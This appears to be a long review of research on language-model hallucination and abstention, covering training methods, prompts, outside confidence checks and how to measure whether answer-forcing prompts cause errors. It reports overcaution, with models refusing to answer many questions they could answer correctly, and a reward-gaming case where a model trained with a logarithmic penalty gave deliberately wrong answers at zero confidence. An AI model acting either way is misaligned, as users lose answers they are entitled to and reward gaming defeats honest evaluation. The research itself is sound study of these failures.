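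In the missing experiment, researchers would identify the components that contribute to errors on plain questions, such as when Harriet Tolley opened her school. They would then silence those components while asking for "the date only", and again while asking about her second school. They would also do the reverse, identifying components that contribute to the forced errors and silencing them on plain questions. If the mechanism is shared, silencing the components found under either kind of prompt should reduce errors under the other much more than silencing random components does, without removing as many right answers. If only the components found under a forcing prompt reduce the forced errors when silenced, the prompt activates a mechanism that the plain question does not.

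## Can models learn to abstain at the right times?

It is easy to make a model abstain more often, but harder to make it abstain on the questions it would get wrong while still answering the rest. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and two versions of it each abstain on 30.

| | Correct answers | Errors | Right abstentions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
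| Version A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Version B | 42 | 28 | 12 | 18 |

Two versions of a model both abstain on 30% of questions. Version A declines only questions it would have got wrong, while Version B declines at random, and most of the questions it declines are ones it would have got right. The abstention rate therefore can't show which version is better calibrated.

How often a model should abstain also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a confidence threshold of 90%, a model should decline a question it has an 80% chance of getting right. Four in five such abstentions will be false, meaning the model would have answered correctly, even though declining was the right policy each time. A full test of abstention calibration therefore has to vary the stated penalty and check that the abstentions change to match.

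One way to compare methods is to divide the number of right answers each one loses by the number of errors it avoids. Version B loses 18 right answers to avoid 12 errors, a ratio of 1.5. If a right answer earns one point, Version B's abstentions raise the total score only when the penalty for an error is more than 1.5 points.

### Training on "I don't know" labels

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, teaches abstention by example. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of it in *TruthRL* to compare with their own method. They had a model answer each training question 256 times. If none of the answers was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the relabelled questions.

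These labels are crude. If the model gets a question right only 1% of the time, it still has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 tries, so the question usually keeps its original label. The labels also describe the model before fine-tuning, which can change what the model can answer.

Models can also learn to abstain too broadly. After fine-tuning on factual questions, the model declined 91% of a set of primary-school maths problems, and its accuracy on the set fell from 83% to 2%.

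Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, found a milder form of the same problem. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 57,000 answerable maths problems and 23,000 unanswerable ones, for which the worked reasoning ended in an abstention. After further maths training, the model answered 77% of the answerable questions in *AbstentionBench* correctly, compared with 85% for a model they trained by another method. When the prompt told both models to abstain if necessary, the figures fell to 68% and 84%.

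### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without "I don't know" labels. The model writes several replies to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. In TruthRL, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

If a group of four replies contains two wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5. The abstentions score above that average, so they become more likely. If the group contains three right answers and one abstention, the average is 0.75, and the abstention becomes less likely. Abstaining scores above average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which amounts to favoring abstention when the model's confidence is below 50%.

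Wei and colleagues also tried a binary reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer, so an abstention scores the same as an error. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, which it answered from memory. The researchers trained the model on only one of the four sets.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
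| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained at almost the same rate, but TruthRL gave 11 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Compared with the original model, TruthRL gave about 33 fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer per hundred. The loss of right answers is a little larger when measured against the binary reward, because training for accuracy alone would have added some. TruthRL also transferred better to the primary-school maths problems, declining 3% and getting 85% right.

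The researchers then varied the reward for abstaining in a test where the model could consult retrieved documents. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 moves the ideal confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. Errors fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%, so the model lost about 1.7 right answers for each error it avoided. That is close to what good calibration would produce, since a well-calibrated model would newly decline questions it had a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly, losing between one and three right answers per error avoided.

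The method depends on a good grader. When the researchers graded answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on nearly every question and, judging by its published scores, got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which would have given the model little reason to answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues reward accurate confidence instead of abstention. Their method, RLCR, comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer together with a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward, which in simpler notation is

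$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it scores 0.51 for a right answer and −0.09 for a wrong one, an average of 0.09. If it states 0.9, it scores 0.99 or −0.81, an average of −0.27. The average is highest when *q* equals *p*, the true chance of being right, and it is then *p*². The model can therefore raise its average score both by answering better and by stating its confidence accurately.

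The squared penalty matters because some other rules that reward honesty can also favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the same model would average about −0.31 by honestly stating a confidence of 0.3. It could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which incurs no penalty. In a toy task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty did almost exactly that and got nothing right, while one trained with the squared penalty got 34.4% right.

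A model trained with RLCR always answers, so software or the user has to decide which answers to trust. They can accept only answers whose stated confidence is above a cut-off, which a developer can change without retraining the model. But a prompt such as "reply with the date only" leaves no room for either a confidence figure or "I don't know".

### The hallucination tax

Much reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards right answers and gives nothing for abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect of such training on four open models, using about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards.

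The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a key condition. Only "I don't know" earned a point on these problems.

| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
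| Right on primary-school maths | 90% | 85% |
| Right on a 2023 maths competition | 57% | 50% |

The unanswerable problems more than restored the lost abstentions, but they lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on these two sets and by less on three others. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to abstain until 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

The share of unanswerable problems in training affects whether abstaining scores higher than answering. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable and has probability *p* of solving an answerable one. If 10% are unanswerable, "I don't know" scores 0.1 points on average and an answer scores 0.9 × *p*, so abstaining is better whenever *p* is below about 11%. If half are unanswerable, abstaining scores 0.5 and an answer can't average more than that unless the model learns to recognize unanswerable problems.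 This may be why Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on answerable problems was about 36% with no unanswerable problems in training but 25% when they made up half. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's accuracy barely changed.

Shi and colleagues present the result on factual questions as evidence that training on maths taught the models to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The test can't establish this, because all the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" to all of them would have scored 100%. R-Tuning's failure on primary-school maths shows that a model can start abstaining indiscriminately when it moves to a new kind of question.

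The training problems also contained mistakes. OpenAI's o3-mini generated the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of a sample of 300 failed a manual check. When a supposedly unanswerable problem could still be solved, the reward taught the model to abstain when it should have answered.

### Prompts that invite or reward abstention

Giving a model permission to abstain requires no training, but the effect is hard to predict. In the study of PopQA described earlier, Zong and colleagues told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. They compared this with I-CALM, a longer prompt that asks for a confidence score and tells the model it will get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. I-CALM also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess so that they could count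 false abstentions.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

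When the prompt simply allowed abstaining, Llama almost completely stopped answering, and GPT-5 mini abstained on more than half of the questions it could have answered correctly. I-CALM avoided these extremes, but the models still answered too often for the announced payoff. Abstaining earned 0.4 points, so answering was worthwhile only with a more than 70% chance of being right. Only 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, and fewer than half of Llama's.

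The size of the penalty again had little effect. In a variant of the test, Zong and colleagues raised it from 1 point to 100, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. About 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with either penalty. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a much larger effect, lowering the share of wrong answers to about 29%.

The confidence score seems to have prevented needless abstention. Without it, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%. Selecting the same number of answers by highest stated confidence, rather than by GPT-5 mini's own decisions about when to abstain, reduced the share of wrong answers from 36% to 32%.

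*When Should LLMs Abstain?* tests a more elaborate prompt on eleven models. The model first lists the information it needs to answer, then rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. But the models answered only 87.6% of the questions, so right answers fell from about 87% to 79%. The models lost roughly two right answers for each error they avoided, a much worse ratio than I-CALM's, partly because they made few errors to begin with.

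The long system prompt in *AbstentionBench* did better in this respect, since it increased abstention without significantly increasing false abstentions.

### Checks outside the model

A developer can also let the model answer everything and use separate software to decide which answers to show. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training the model itself to abstain.

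Comparing the accuracy of two methods that can abstain is fair only if both answer the same share of questions. For example, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is more reliable, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

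The method first trains the model only for accuracy, using the binary reward that removed all abstention in the TruthRL experiments. A separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds those below a cut-off. The most consistent estimator was a probe that reads the model's internal state. The method needs the accuracy training but no training in abstention.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. When the new method and R-Tuning answered the same share of questions, 20.9% of the new method's answers were wrong, compared with 29.0% of R-Tuning's. In the comparison with UCPO, a 2026 successor to TruthRL that adjusts its rewards during training, the figures were 22.6% and 32.0%. The new method's advantage over TruthRL itself averaged only 1.5 points, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

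The comparison also suggests that TruthRL's advantage came mainly from giving better answers, whereas Wei and colleagues had attributed it to the model getting better at identifying which questions it could answer correctly. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model had answered 84.3% wrongly. When the researchers left the original model unchanged and withheld its answers whenever repeated attempts disagreed in meaning, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. With both methods, about one abstention in six was unnecessary because the original model's answer was correct.

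An outside cut-off is also easier to adjust than an abstention reward. Zhang's group retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.5, and in eight of nine cases the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points. Wei's group had seen a change of 18 points over the same range, but with retrieved documents available. Adjusting the reward may have little effect when every reply sampled for a question abstains, because the replies then earn equal rewards and training has no signal that an answer might have been right.

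Other checks look for a mismatch instead of low confidence. *Answering the Wrong Question* bases one, called Trace Inversion, on its theory of misread questions. The model first writes out its reasoning. Then, given only that reasoning, it reconstructs the question the reasoning seems to answer. The software uses a vote among three separate comparisons to decide whether the reconstructed question matches the original, and abstains if it doesn't.

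One test question described a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone, then asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text did not contain the answer. When gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question from its own reasoning, it produced one about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which can be answered with a stereotype.

Trace Inversion beat five other methods in 33 of 36 combinations of four models and nine question sets. On average it made the right decision 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 52% to 65% for the best alternative. This score counts missed errors and false abstentions equally, so it doesn't show how many right answers the method withholds.

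The method may also miss many false presuppositions. If a model accepts that Harriet Tolley had a second school and reasons about when it opened, the reconstructed question will match the original. The paper lists false premises among the cases its theory covers, but none of its nine question sets is devoted to them.

### Do the methods work under pressure?

Most of these experiments made abstaining easy, or at least did nothing to discourage it.

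| Method | Did the tests include answer demands? | Did they include false presuppositions? |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | Only a mild form: some questions named the possible answers | No separate result |
| Training with unanswerable maths | No; every prompt offered "I don't know" | Some problems had impossible conditions |
| I-CALM | Only after an abstention, to measure its cost | No; every question had an answer |
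| Accuracy training with a cut-off | No | No |
| Trace Inversion | Only a mild form: some questions listed options | No dedicated set |

TruthRL's mild test used questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?" Errors fell from 40% to 17% while abstentions rose only from 11% to 15%, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

Li and colleagues tested whether models trained to abstain still do so when the prompt doesn't mention abstention. They used *AbstentionBench*, which includes false-premise questions, and scored models from 0 to 100, with lower scores for both missed and needless abstentions. A 4-billion-parameter model with abstention training scored 74.9 when told to abstain where appropriate and 62.3 without that instruction. They conclude that the model's abstention depended largely on the prompt.

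But a similar model without abstention training fell a little further, from 72.5 to 58.6, so the training helped slightly more when the prompt did not mention abstaining. Li's group propose a different remedy, which is to train the model to judge which of two worked solutions is more trustworthy before its ordinary maths training. This model scored 72.1 when the prompt mentioned abstaining and 64.5 when it did not. The scores combine all kinds of question, so they don't show how any of the models handled false premises.

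*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on ten unanswerable questions with instructions that demanded a confident answer. The model invented answers to five of them. With a system prompt telling it to abstain when evidence was insufficient, it invented none, but it wrongly abstained on one of ten answerable questions.

Hintsanen also tried an outside check that blocked answers if they varied between attempts or had little support in the supplied text. When prompts demanded an answer, the check let through one invented answer out of ten and caused no false abstentions. It did much worse when two sources contradicted each other, missing seven out of ten errors, because the model consistently repeated one source's answer. These rates are very rough because the test used only ten questions of each kind and only older OpenAI models.

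Moon's experiment, described earlier, is less encouraging, because asking for a short reply undid nearly all the abstention a model had learned in training.

A check outside the model might be more robust, since a demand for an answer can't change the software's cut-off. But the check depends on the signal the software reads, which a false presupposition might weaken. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the prompt in this way in any of their comparisons.

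### How much abstention should users accept?

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* compares a model that abstains with a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist. Declining can be the responsible choice, though being safer means losing some right answers. The comparison works best when the user can seek an answer elsewhere.

Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a complaint for damages. If the friend has just filed a case in the same court, answering may be reasonable, especially when the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. A friend who has only watched legal dramas should say "I don't know". The right threshold for answering depends on the basis for the answer and on what the user would do without it, and a chatbot often has little information about what the user would do.

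The harm from too much caution is easy to overlook because users never see the right answers that a model withholds. GPT-5 mini's answers looked more reliable when it was allowed to abstain, but a user would have lost more than half of the facts it could have supplied. A model could instead give a doubtful answer and state its confidence, so that the user can decide whether to rely on it. Li and colleagues object that warning users an answer may be unreliable gives them little to act on. This approach also fails when the answer is put into a form or table without the warning.

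OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles don't specify how many right answers a user should lose to avoid one error. OpenAI ranks right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, but that ranking holds for any penalty for wrong answers above zero, so it is compatible with a confidence threshold of 1% or 99%. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its uncertainty, and also warns that excessive caution has real downsides. A company that builds a medical tool can choose a threshold for that purpose, but a general chatbot has to serve both a patient checking a dose and a student who wants a guess for a quiz.

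## How can one tell whether the prompt caused a hallucination?

An experimenter can test whether the prompt caused a hallucination by asking the question again without the answer-forcing instruction and keeping everything else the same. This comparison is needed because a model that invents an opening date for Harriet Tolley's school after the instruction "reply with the date only" might have invented one without the instruction too.

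A single question can't establish a general effect, so in a sound experiment the experimenter asks the same model the same set of questions in several wordings, collects repeated replies to each, and grades every reply as correct, wrong or abstained. The experimenter also has to record the grades for each question, because totals don't show which answers changed.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an experimenter asks a model 200 factual questions in a neutral wording, then asks them again with a demand for an answer. Each row below shows how the replies to the neutral wording changed when the model was asked again.

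| Reply to the neutral wording | Correct when forced | Wrong when forced | Abstained when forced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong | 5 | 55 | 0 | 60 |
| Abstained | 10 | 105 | 5 | 120 |
| Total | 30 | 165 | 5 | 200 |

The model gave 165 wrong answers under the forcing wording. On 110 of those questions (67%), it had not given a wrong answer under the neutral wording. The overall error rate rose from 30% to 82.5%.

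The 67% is a share of the errors made under the forcing wording, and it helps to explain errors that have already happened. The 52.5 points are a share of all 200 questions, and a user can use them to predict the effect of changing the prompt. They are net of the 5 errors that the demand happened to remove (110 − 5 = 105, which is 52.5% of 200). The two figures could be far apart for a very cautious model. If it made one error under the neutral wording, then made the same error and three new ones under the forcing wording, 75% of its forced errors would be new, but its error rate would have risen by only 1.5 points.

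Totals are enough to calculate the rise in errors but not the share of errors that are new. If the experimenter had published only the bottom row and the right-hand column, the number of questions answered wrongly both times could have been anything from 25 to 60, and the share of new errors anything from 64% to 85%. Likewise, we can tell from the GPT-5-mini totals described earlier only that at least 73% of the model's errors when told to guess were new.

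Of the 110 new errors, 105 replaced an abstention, which is what a lower threshold for answering would produce. The other 5 replaced a right answer, so the demand for an answer changed what the model answered and not just whether it answered.

All these figures depend on the wording chosen for comparison. Suppose the experimenter had instead compared the demand with "If you don't know, say so", and the model had made only 20 errors under that wording, all on questions it also got wrong when forced. Then 145 of the 165 forced errors (88%) would count as new.

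### Chance or cause?

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models that are secretly identical. On some questions, one will be right and the other wrong purely by chance.

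Chance can also make a wording look responsible for errors it didn't cause. Suppose the wording has no effect and the model has a 30% chance of error each time it answers any question. With one reply to each wording, it would make about 60 errors on 200 questions under either wording, but only about 18 questions would be wrong under both. The other 42 of the 60 errors under the second wording, or 70%, would look as if that wording had caused them. That share is higher than the 67% in the worked example. The rise of 52.5 points is much better evidence of an effect, because chance alone would leave the two error totals about equal.

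Comparing repeated replies to the neutral and forcing wordings solves most of this problem. If the model gets Tolley's date wrong in 2 of 10 replies to the neutral wording and 9 of 10 replies to the forcing one, the demand for an answer has probably made an error on that question much more likely. About two of the nine errors would have been expected anyway, but an experimenter can't tell which two, and so can only estimate the probability that the prompt caused the error in a single reply.

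Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how much of the variation in models' replies comes from chance. They gave four models about 400 questions from three tests, each in seven equivalent wordings, and collected five replies to every wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, replies differed in correctness more often across wordings than within one. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, Qwen-3 8B's replies differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within one. The wording mattered, but a study with one reply per wording would have attributed all 17.2% to it.

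Making the model always choose the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness but not quite all variation. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because of small inconsistencies in the software that runs the models. One can also keep the randomness but use the same random numbers on both sides of a comparison. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that this reduced the number of replies needed to compare two models by up to 75%. They didn't use it to compare two wordings, where the reduction might be smaller.

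### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers without changing the error rate. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* (ICLR 2025) calls this effect prompt multiplicity. It reports that on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT, more than half of the responses switched between correct and incorrect depending on the prompt.

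Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 open models. On Med-HALT, they changed only the order of the multiple-choice options. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% whatever the order, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, yet it changed its choice on about 60% of the questions. Of the six largest models, one from each family, five changed their choice on at least half the questions.

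That measure counts a question if any two versions of the prompt led to different choices, even if both were wrong, so the share of questions that switched between right and wrong could be smaller. It can also only grow as researchers try more versions. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the chance that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same choice, and treat an answer as stable if this is at least 80%. For example, if nine of ten versions lead to one option and the tenth to another, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or exactly 80%, so the answer counts as stable.

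One method divides answers into stable correct answers, stable errors, and unstable answers, which may be right or wrong. For example, one Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B gave an unstable answer, choosing different drugs when the options were reordered. The assistant version of the same model made a stable error, choosing tetracycline every time despite its known risks in pregnancy. Most errors on Med-HALT were unstable, while most errors on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were stable.

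Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the software selected the option to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, rather than having the model write a reply. But this method left the model no way to abstain, so the study compares one forced choice with another and can't show the added effect of demanding an answer.

An unstable error is sensitive to the prompt, but blaming any particular prompt for it would be misleading. If a model is guessing, reordering the options may turn a wrong guess into a right one on one question and do the reverse on another, and no order is worse on average. Prompts that demand an answer are different because they shift responses to many questions in the same direction, from abstentions to errors.

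The scoring method may exaggerate some effects of wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. Gemma 2's accuracy on science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when software scored it by comparing the probabilities of the options. When another language model graded its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. People also graded GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, and for 88% of the questions the grade was the same under all twelve templates. That figure may hide some changes, though, because twelve different wrong answers to a question all get the same grade.

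Similarly, *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated at nearly the same average rate under three wordings of a prompt that required it to name the authors of academic papers. The Med-HALT results show why individual answers can still change with the wording when the average rate does not.

### Dividing the blame between prompt and model

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose a framework for deciding whether hallucinations come from the prompt or from the model. Their first measure, prompt sensitivity, is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate across all *n* prompts:

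$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|H_i - \bar{H}\right|$$

Prompt sensitivity measures how much hallucination varies across prompts for a fixed model, and model variability measures how much it varies across models for a fixed prompt. A score is high if it is above the median, which is 0.079 for prompt sensitivity and 0.057 for model variability. A model with high prompt sensitivity and low model variability is "prompt-dominant", and one with low prompt sensitivity and high model variability is "model-dominant". If both scores are high, the hallucinations have a "mixed origin", and if both are low, they are unclassified "noise".

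The researchers tested five open models with five kinds of prompt, using three random seeds and 100 examples from each of three datasets. Vague or misleading prompts produced hallucinations 38.3% of the time, while prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning did so 18.1% of the time. In these tests, Llama 2 13B was prompt-dominant, DeepSeek 67B was model-dominant, and the other three were mixed.

Varying the prompt while holding the model fixed, and then the reverse, is a sensible approach, and repeating the test with different seeds guards against some chance effects. But the labels don't follow reliably from the measurements:

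- **Median cut-offs are relative.** Some models will normally fall above the median even if prompts hardly affect any of them. A model that hallucinates 20% of the time under four prompts and 40% under a fifth has a prompt sensitivity of 0.064, which counts as low although the fifth prompt doubled its errors.
- **Distance from the average has no direction.** DeepSeek had the highest model variability and also the *lowest* hallucination rate, 23.2%. A model can be far from the others because it is better.
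- **Shared errors count as noise.** If every model repeated the same myth under every prompt, both measures would be zero, even though such an error would probably come from the training text.
- **One label breaks the rule.** Mistral 7B scored 0.078 and 0.053, below both cut-offs, but the researchers labelled it mixed instead of unclassified.

The evidence has other weaknesses. One of the "vague or misleading" prompts contains "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", so this category mixes vagueness with false belief. The example of a specific factual prompt tells the model to answer "UNKNOWN" if unsure, so it may reduce errors by permitting abstention, which the study does not categorize separately. The researchers also give hallucination rates for GPT-4 but later write that they did not evaluate it.

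Their examples show how hard it is to classify a single error. They attribute DeepSeek's statement that Pluto is the largest planet to the model itself, yet the model corrected the error when the prompt included examples. Their own test counts an error as prompt-related if it disappears under a better prompt, so this one should count as prompt-related. The test is also doubtful, because a better prompt can correct an error that the original prompt didn't cause, as when step-by-step reasoning corrects a mistake in arithmetic.

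Even with better measurements, we can't always tell how many errors the prompt caused and how many the model caused. Suppose two models have these error rates, which are again invented.

| | Neutral wording | Forcing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 20% | 75% |
| Model that nearly always answers | 75% | 80% |

The error rate is 60 points higher in the bottom right cell than in the top left. Changing the prompt first adds 55 points, and then changing the model adds 5. In the opposite order, the model accounts for 55 points and the prompt for 5. Neither order is more correct, because a forcing prompt adds many errors only when the model would otherwise have abstained.

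Anh-Hoang and colleagues recognize that prompts and models interact, and they offer a third measure, the joint attribution score, to capture this. When every model receives every prompt, the score is zero if the prompt and model effects simply add up and positive if they don't. It can reveal an interaction but can't show how much of it is due to the prompt or the model. We can still determine how much a particular change of prompt affects a particular model. In the table, the change adds 55 points for the cautious model and 5 for the other.

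### Wordings that change the question

Comparing prompts can mislead if they ask for different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants of a prompt to keep the task, content, answer format and scoring the same. "Reply with the date only" changes the format, so it doesn't count as a paraphrase. An experimenter can instead write several paraphrases of the neutral prompt and several of the forcing one, then check whether the results differ more between the two groups than within each group.

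*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gives an example of wording that may have changed the task. When a user insisted on a claim that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, gpt-oss's abstention rate was 41 points higher than when it received no hint. Answer-forcing would be expected to lower that rate, but the insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it couldn't do so counted as an abstention.

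False presuppositions cause a similar difficulty. The questions introduced at the start about Tolley's second school and her only school have different right answers, so a difference in their error rates could reflect the presupposition, the change of subject, or both. A closer match for "When did Harriet Tolley open her second school?" would be "Did Harriet Tolley open a second school and, if so, when?" The right answer to both is that she opened only one, but only the first question assumes she opened a second.

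### Hedged answers

A hedged answer such as "I'm not certain, but perhaps 1853" is hard to grade. The SimpleQA instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) count a wrong answer as incorrect even if it is hedged this way. *AbstentionBench* can count a reply with enough caveats as an abstention. The same reply could therefore raise the error rate in one study and lower it in another.

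The grading method matters most when a prompt changes how models hedge. Moon compared two graders with carefully checked labels for 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies, but a simple program that looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence agreed on only 83.8%. In the main experiment, models abstained and said so in the first sentence in 12.7% of replies, and abstained without saying so there in another 7.7%. A program that misses these less explicit abstentions under a neutral prompt may count them as errors, which would make a later demand for an answer look less harmful than it was.

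Language models make grading mistakes too. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a model and a person disagreed on 16 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions, and in 10 of those, only the model labeled the reply an abstention. Extra information can also sway a grader. In *MARO* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports, identical answers received different grades when the grader saw different records of how the system had produced them. In a comparison of prompts, hiding from the grader the instruction that accompanied each question would reduce this risk.

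Hedged guesses are best counted separately. If 30 of the 110 new errors in the worked example began with "my best guess is", they would still be errors but not hallucinations. The forcing wording would then have produced 135 hallucinations, of which 80 (59%) were new.

### Unknown and unanswerable questions in one test

When a prompt demands an answer, a forced guess is sometimes right if the model just doesn't know the answer, but never right if nobody can answer the question. Adding unanswerable questions to a test therefore makes the demand look more harmful, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

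Many tests don't separate questions that have no answer from questions the model can't answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that *AbstentionBench* divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A model gets no credit for abstaining on a very hard maths problem it can't solve, since the problem has an answer.

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted 18 models to identify which kind of gap had kept them from answering. On questions requiring knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for identifying unanswerable questions but 29 for identifying its own limits. Models sometimes attributed their own limits to the question. When asked which joke somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008, they often classified the question as vague, although it has a definite answer. An experimenter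 therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to separate unanswerable questions from those beyond the model's limits.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids the problem by including two versions of each multiple-choice question, both with the same wording and an option to abstain. The first version lists the right answer, and the second replaces it with a wrong one. Abstaining on the first is a false abstention, while choosing any of the proposed answers on the second is an error. Running both versions under a neutral prompt and a forcing prompt would show how many wrong answers the forcing prompt adds with and without a right answer available.
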